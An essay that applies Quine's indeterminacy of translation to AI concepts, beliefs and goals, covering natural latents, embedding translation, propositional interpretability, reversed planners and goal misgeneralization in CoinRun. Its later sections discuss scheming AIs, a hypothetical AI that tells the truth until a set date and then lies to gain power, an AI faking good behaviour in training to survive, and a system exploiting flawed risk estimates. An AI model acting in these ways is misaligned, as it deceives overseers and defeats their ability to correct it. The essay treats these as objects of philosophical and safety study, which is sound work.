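Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss Quine's rabbit, but their definitions do not distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Let R equal 1 when a rabbit is present and 0 otherwise, and let U do the same for undetached rabbit parts. R and U have the same value in every possible situation, so they are the same variable in probability theory. If R is a natural latent, then so is U, and the theorem cannot determine which of them Alice has in mind.

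The theorem identifies a latent only up to recoding. Alice might track the coin's chance of heads while Bob tracks its chance of tails, so her 0.7 is his 0.3. This difference is harmless because both numbers describe the same coin. But in the rabbit case, the rival descriptions concern different objects, much as they do under a proxy function.

Redundancy makes it especially hard to choose between the whole rabbit and its parts. An informal essay also called *Natural Latents* suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs, and the same presumably goes for rabbits. Within a single rabbit, the ear and the foot both contain the animal's genome. When every part carries the same information, we have no reason to assign that information to the whole animal rather than to the ear. A latent is also information, whereas a word like "gavagai" is supposed to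 be true of particular things.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes close to this point by describing the indeterminacy of translation as a failure of identifiability, in which the same sequence of observations can lead to different estimation targets and internal states. This description is broader than Quine's thesis because it also covers ordinary underdetermination.

Someone could reply that prediction and communication need only the shared variable. If Alice says "gavagai" and Bob then expects what she expects, they have communicated, whether the word is true of rabbits or of their parts. In general, a difference in concepts that affects what anyone predicts or does will appear as a difference between variables. For example, someone who wants as many rabbits as possible will act differently from someone who wants as much rabbit meat as possible, but the number of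 rabbits and their total weight are different variables, and the theorem does not merge them. This reply is convincing about prediction and behavior, but like Armstrong's, it sets aside the question of reference. Anyone who wants to say that an AI's word "rabbit" refers only to rabbits needs a further principle.

### Lewis's answer to Putnam

David Lewis offered such a principle in the 1980s, in reply to an argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined an ideal theory, one that is consistent and fits all possible observations. If the world contains enough objects, some way of assigning the theory's words to them will make every sentence true. So if reference only has to make our theory true, an ideal theory cannot be false. Most people think it could be. Putnam expected opponents to add that words must have the right causal connection to their referents. He answered that this only adds more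 sentences to the theory, and that "cause" can be reinterpreted like any other word.

Lewis replied that a correct interpretation has to satisfy the constraint on reference itself, however anyone interprets the words that describe that constraint. He favoured naturalness as the constraint. Natural properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things, while less natural ones group unlike things together. Lewis held that among the interpretations that fit what speakers say, the correct one assigns their words the more natural properties. In the world of three animals, the remapped word "white" was true of a red fox and a white rabbit but false of a white owl. Whiteness is more natural than the property this remapped word picks out, so by Lewis's constraint the ordinary interpretation is correct.

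Critics object that this assumes what is in dispute. Even if some properties are more natural than others, defenders need a further argument to show that words tend to refer to the natural ones, and a sceptic can describe a rival reference relation that favours other properties. Lewis argued largely that words have fairly determinate meanings and that only a constraint of this kind could explain how. Quine denied that words have such meanings, so he had no reason to accept the constraint.

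Naturalness may also fail to separate the candidate meanings clearly in Quine's own examples. "Undetached rabbit part" takes slightly longer to define than "rabbit", so rabbits are presumably slightly more natural. It is less clear that rabbits are more natural than rabbit stages, particularly for Lewis, who held that lasting objects are made up of their stages.

Natural latents could give Lewis's idea some mathematical content, because their definition provides a test of whether a variable is natural that doesn't need a list of privileged properties. The natural abstraction hypothesis is also easier to test than his principle, since it predicts what minds will learn. But predicting which variables minds will learn does not determine what their words refer to, which is what Lewis wanted naturalness to do.

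### Different senses, different goals

The prediction is controversial. An online essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. The essay does not mention Quine, and its argument is quite different from his. It holds that different systems have different concepts, which presupposes a fact about which concepts each one has.

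In one of its examples, a system with a black-and-white camera will have no concept of blue, even if it explores the same world as a system with a colour camera. The most useful example is a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, in which a program moves a cursor and can flip the square beneath it. Suppose the program scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A short program will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", but a program with plenty of memory can list what to do at each square and needs neither concept. If the points go instead to white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle, a short program will use "rim" and "middle".

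Memory and goals can therefore change a system's concepts even when the world and the senses stay the same. The essay concludes that defenders of the hypothesis must require systems to have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, which brings them close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

In the discussion below the essay, one defender accepts only the requirement of similar surroundings. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they acquired both concepts as their abilities grew. On this view, systems with different goals and constraints should still converge if those goals and constraints reward general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire them. Weaker systems will use only some of the natural abstractions. A very powerful system could do without them, for example by simulating every particle, but it would need enormous amounts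 of computation or data. Another commenter imagines both programs on the same board, where each has to predict the other's moves and so needs the other's concepts.

These replies deal with the grid game, which requires no general ability. They also make the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a system that fails to converge is not yet capable enough. The defender does offer two tests: highly capable systems with different goals should end up with the same concepts, and the natural abstractions should form a discrete set, with no continuous range of alternatives between them.

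A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that some abstractions are useful but doubts that there is a unique natural set, since rival schools of science often describe the same phenomenon in different terms. If there is no unique set, an AI might have many useful concepts, including ours, and people would still have to find ours among them.

### Evidence from neural networks

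Researchers were comparing the concepts of neural networks long before anyone proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that a network's concepts are positions in a space of possible activity, where similar things lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could say when two networks had the same space, since the networks might have different numbers of neurons that respond to different things. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that only the distances between activity patterns matter. They show both networks the same stimuli, measure the distance between every pair of activity patterns within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling either space does not change the correlation.

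They tested the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four different numerical formats, a little like species with different eyes. Networks that used the same format but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87 with each other. Correlations between networks that used different formats were above 0.8 for three of the formats, although one of those three correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two before training. Networks that used the fourth format, which was almost unrelated to the rest, matched the others somewhat less well.

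Churchland used these results to argue that neural networks could support a robust theory of translation. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzon (1999) recognized that an opponent of Quine might use this argument against the inscrutability of reference, but argued that Laakso and Cottrell's measure still allows more than one translation between networks. The measure's design supports his conclusion because it pairs activity patterns by the stimulus that produced them. A photograph of a rabbit therefore contributes one point to the comparison whether a network represents rabbits or their parts.

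High correlations can also hide differences that an experiment would reveal, such as whether a network detects wolves or the snow behind them.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models use incompatible lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between two models' embeddings without paired examples, using a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by the other. The training rewarded translations that resembled the other model's embeddings, preserved the relations between texts, and returned to their starting point when translated back. This task is in some ways harder than radical translation, because the linguist can at least see the rabbit that the speaker sees.

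The test of a translation was whether the closest genuine embedding, out of 8,192 (or 800 for tweets), came from the same text. The results varied with the pair of models and the kind of text.

| Test | Correct matches, lowest to highest pair |
|---|---|
| Passages like those in training, five text models | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 100% |
| From a text model to CLIP, a model of images and text | 0% to 35% |
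| From CLIP to a text model | 0% to 72% |

On the passages in the top row, comparing the untranslated embeddings did no better than chance when the models came from different base networks. On medical records, no such pair exceeded 60%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Training also needed a fair amount of data. For one pair of models, cutting one side's training set from 50,000 embeddings to 10,000 reduced correct matches from 81% to 1%.

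The successes are strong evidence of shared structure. The corners of one equilateral triangle can be matched with the corners of another in six equally good ways, and if embeddings were that symmetrical, the translator would have had no basis for choosing one match over another. Real embeddings are evidently irregular enough for the translator to identify texts from their arrangement. But matching texts with texts doesn't determine what the texts are about. If one model's embedding of "A rabbit ran past" can be read as concerning rabbit stages, so can the other's, and the match between them will be just as good.

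The results also fit both explanations of convergence. The text models learned from human writing by similar methods, so they may agree because some concepts fit the world better than others or because the models are alike. CLIP, which learned partly from images, is a stronger test, and the translations to and from it were much weaker. Jha and colleagues consider these translations promising and expect better training methods to improve them. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embeddings with linear transformations. As with alignment maps, a match through a simple map is better evidence of shared structure than one through a complicated map. Comparing systems with different senses and goals, trained on little human-made data, would better distinguish the two explanations.

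## Whether an AI's beliefs and goals are determinate

Even if researchers could match all of an AI's concepts with human ones, they still would not know what it believed or wanted. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It might also represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Philosophers call states such as beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as the proposition that a war has begun.

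### From translation to interpretation

Radical interpretation is the task of working out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. An interpreter has to work them out together because what people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe. Suppose a speaker says "Gavagai" when a hare runs past. The interpreter can take the word to mean "rabbit" and conclude that the speaker made a mistake, or take it to cover hares too and conclude that the speaker was right. Davidson's remedy was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter should, other things being equal, prefer the interpretation that makes the subject mostly right and reasonable. Lewis adopted a version of this principle.

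Philosophers have allowed the interpreter different evidence:

- Davidson, in 1973, allowed only facts about behaviour, as Quine had.
- Lewis, in 1974, allowed every physical fact about the subject, an imaginary man called Karl.
- Chalmers proposes to start from the computational facts about an AI, which include its structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings.

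Lewis did not think that anyone could carry out his task in real life, since nobody knows that much about a person's brain. Researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, so Chalmers sets them the practical challenge of thought logging, which means using those facts to list the AI's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 would win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinite, since someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A thought logger might therefore list only the active or important attitudes.

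Existing methods are better at finding something like beliefs than at finding goals. Researchers often train a probe, a small program that predicts a feature of the world from a network's activity. To train it, they need examples for which they already know the right answer. They can check where a queen is by looking at the chessboard, but they have no comparable way to check what goals a network has.

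### Could two logs both be right?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, cites Quine against this proposal. If an AI's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation attributes to it, several incompatible sets of attitudes might satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. There would then be no unique log to recover, and the entries would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract calls the attitudes "radically underdetermined", but it concludes that there may be no further fact to find, which is a stronger claim than ordinary underdetermination.

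It does not give an example of two such logs, but one is easy to construct on the model of a proxy function. Wherever the chess log refers to a piece, a rival log could refer to the current stage of that piece, with the rest adjusted to fit. The two logs predict the same moves.

Charity rules out many bad logs, such as one in which the program believes its queen is a bishop and wins by luck. It does not rule out the log about stages, which credits the program with just as many true beliefs. A requirement of rationality doesn't rule it out either. The usual requirement, as Chalmers roughly puts it, is that a system desires p if it acts in a way that will bring about p, provided its beliefs are true. When two propositions are true in exactly the same circumstances, any action that brings about one brings about the other.

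Whether the two logs differ depends on what a proposition is. On one common view, propositions are built out of concepts, so a proposition about queens differs from one about stages of queens. On another, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The two logs then have identical entries, and someone who accepts the inscrutability of reference can still believe in a unique log. But that log counts all mathematical truths as a single belief, since they are true in all the same worlds.

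Someone could instead reject the idea that interpretation fixes attitudes and hold that an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. On Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that p if and only if the probability of p is 1 given the state and suitable background conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy informational, causal and several other theories of representation. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited this internal record, the model's moves changed to match.

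The experiment is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board. But a tile and a stage of a tile always occur together, so the model's activity carries the same information about both. Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses a state often leave some indeterminacy in what the state represents, and that philosophers increasingly combine these theories with informational ones. Combining them still does not distinguish tiles from their stages.

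Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a disagreement that would matter much more. Language models often behave differently after a slight change of wording. This could be because each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or because the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. These interpretations attribute very different attitudes to the model. At present this looks like underdetermination, because evidence bears on which interpretation is right: a model that aims to please should change its answers according to what the user seems to want.

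Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how "belief" and "desire" apply to them. This indeterminacy would resemble the carbon-14 case more than Quine's rabbits, because people could respond by making the concepts more precise.

### One policy, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the same behaviour fits even directly opposed goals. They consider machines that try to learn what people want by watching what they do. A policy π specifies what a person would do in every situation. A reward function R scores the person's options, and a planner p, which includes all the person's biases, turns R into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

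Now define a reversed planner, −p, by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying it to the reversed reward gives

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A person who walks up to a coin may want the coin and plan well, or may want to avoid it and choose the actions that serve that goal worst. Further observation cannot settle which is true, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. Every reward function fits every policy, since a planner could ignore the reward and produce the same policy regardless.

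Scientists often choose the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both parts adds very little to the program. Some absurd pairs, such as a planner that ignores rewards combined with a reward of zero for everything, are about as simple as any pair can be. A sensible pair is probably more complicated because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. That sensible pairs are more complicated is a conjecture, and the results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

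Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or as approximately rational behaviour. They compare their result with David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They do not appeal to Quine, but the reversed pair closely resembles Massey's translation manual, which treats assertions as denials.

Access to an AI's internals does not necessarily settle what its goals are. Suppose one chess program scores each move and plays the one with the highest score, while another reverses the sign of every score and plays the one with the lowest. The reversed signs are no reason to think the second program wants to lose, because a score represents a desire only through its role in choosing actions. Chalmers thinks this link to action is plausibly part of what it is to have desires. The link rules out a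 complete reversal, but it is less useful for partial irrationality. Someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number may have been misled or may, for the moment, value it more. An account of desire has to allow for some mistakes, and the link does not determine how many.

### Is there a goal behind the behaviour?

Some writers doubt that AIs have underlying goals. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) contrast goal realism, the view that an AI has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour, with goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour. They defend reductionism as part of an argument that AIs are unlikely to scheme, that is, to pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They cite philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Alex Rosenberg rather than Quine, although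 Chalmers places Dennett in a tradition that Quine began.

Their best example is a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system contains an explicit objective, but if it considers more plans, it will find ones that exploit flaws in the estimates, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than begin plotting against lawyers. An objective inside a system can therefore be a poor guide to what the whole system does.

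Belrose and Pope also discuss Fodor's example of a frog, which he used to attack the theory of natural selection. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor insisted that there must be a fact about whether the frog is aiming at flies or black dots, and argued that natural selection could not account for it. Belrose and Pope follow Rosenberg in replying that the frog has no such precise inner goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AIs.

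Flies and black dots are easier to separate than rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, because an experimenter can offer the frog a black pellet. If the frog snaps at it, that still leaves open whether the frog mistook the pellet for a fly or correctly caught a dot, a question goal reductionists can decline to answer.

Belrose and Pope's practical conclusion needs more support. They argue in a footnote that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario, but their reassurance covers only likely scenarios. Two AIs could behave identically in all likely scenarios and differently in a rare one, such as an opportunity to seize power. Even a strict reductionist can say that these AIs have different goals, and a developer would want to know which one they had built.

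In the comments, Wentworth objected that goals might reduce to an internal mechanism rather than to behaviour. Wentworth also doubted that training a network as a whole prevents it from developing a separate part for goals, since evolution shaped whole organisms that still have distinct organs. Wentworth thought the essay's claim was probably mostly true of language models and false of people, but called its position behaviourism and said that psychologists had good reasons for abandoning it. A co-author replied that behaviourism suits AI much better, because training algorithms directly make some actions more probable and others less so.

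This reply describes how training works but doesn't settle what it produces. Training changes a network's actions by changing its weights, and two networks that act alike in training can have different weights and act differently later. But neither side has a reliable way to measure goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds that a leading behavioural measure gives counterintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. It also finds that methods that examine a network's activity have trouble separating systems with goals from systems without them.

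### A goal hidden until a certain date

Belrose and Pope deny that AIs have hidden goals. Arvan (2025), in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, fears that they do and that nobody could detect them. Arvan compares an AI that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on a certain date, and then to lie. Everything observed before that date fits both. Arvan concludes that no safety test or study of a network's internals can reliably show that an AI is aligned, meaning that its behaviour accords with human values.

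The argument comes from a paper whose abstract mentions Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction and Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, but not Quine. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date and found green fits both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that someone who has only added small numbers was following the rule for addition, rather than a rule that gives different answers for larger numbers.

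Arvan's truthful and treacherous AIs behave differently after the date, so the example is a case of underdetermination, and Quine's thesis does not support it. Kripke's sceptic goes further and concludes that there is no fact about which rule a person was following. If the sceptic were right, nobody could correctly say that the AI had already learned the treacherous rule, though it might still lie when the date came.

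Arvan also stresses that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of test results. Belrose and Pope give a good reason not to infer from this that misalignment is likely. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet trained networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen. We therefore learn little about how probable rival hypotheses are by counting them. But a commenter on their essay points out that goals differ from arithmetic in an important way, because an AI that understands its situation could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. Good behaviour would help it survive to pursue that goal later.

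### Rabbits, rabbit-years and coins

Choices can be evidence about what a word means to an AI. Suppose someone tells an agent to produce as many "gavagai" as possible, and it must choose between ten rabbits that live for one year each and four that live for three. The first option is better if "gavagai" are rabbits (10 to 4), and the second is better if they are year-long rabbit stages (12 to 10). The length of a stage doesn't change which option is better. With day-long stages, the second still produces more, by 4,380 to 3,650.

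An agent's choice of the ten rabbits is therefore evidence that "gavagai" means "rabbit" only if the agent understands "more" in the ordinary way. A follower of Quine can reinterpret "more" too.

| "Gavagai" is true of | "More" means | Ten rabbits, one year | Four rabbits, three years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | A larger number | 10 | 4 | Ten |
| Year-long rabbit stages | A larger number | 10 | 12 | Four |
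| Year-long rabbit stages | From a larger number of animals | 10 | 4 | Ten |
| Rabbits | A larger total of years lived | 10 | 12 | Four |

The reinterpretation makes the rival scheme more complicated, because the agent presumably uses "more" for other things. "More years" cannot mean "years from a larger number of animals", so the scheme needs a rule for when "more" has its unusual sense, much like Williams's rule for "white". By looking inside the agent, we might learn whether it adds one to its total for each animal or for each year lived, and so predict which option it will choose. We still would not know from this whether it is counting rabbits or counting stages once per animal, since both descriptions fit the same calculation.

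The ambiguous goal of a game-playing agent was a different kind of problem, because researchers could resolve it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" described what the agent had learned equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

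The agent's score alone would have been misleading. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end collected 59% of randomly placed coins. An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them on its way to the end.

Varying the training levels also changed what new agents learned. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. These changes produced agents with a different goal rather than revealing the original agent's goal, which the test levels had already shown.

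"Go right" was still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the component that chose actions had learned different things. This is some support for goal reductionism, since it is hard to say which of them contained the agent's real goal.

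Langosco and colleagues also propose testing whether an agent has a goal by asking whether its path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward or following a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. A popular way of calculating these probabilities treats paths that earn more reward as more likely. This assumes the agent plans reasonably well, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann called for, and it rules out their reversed planner from the start.
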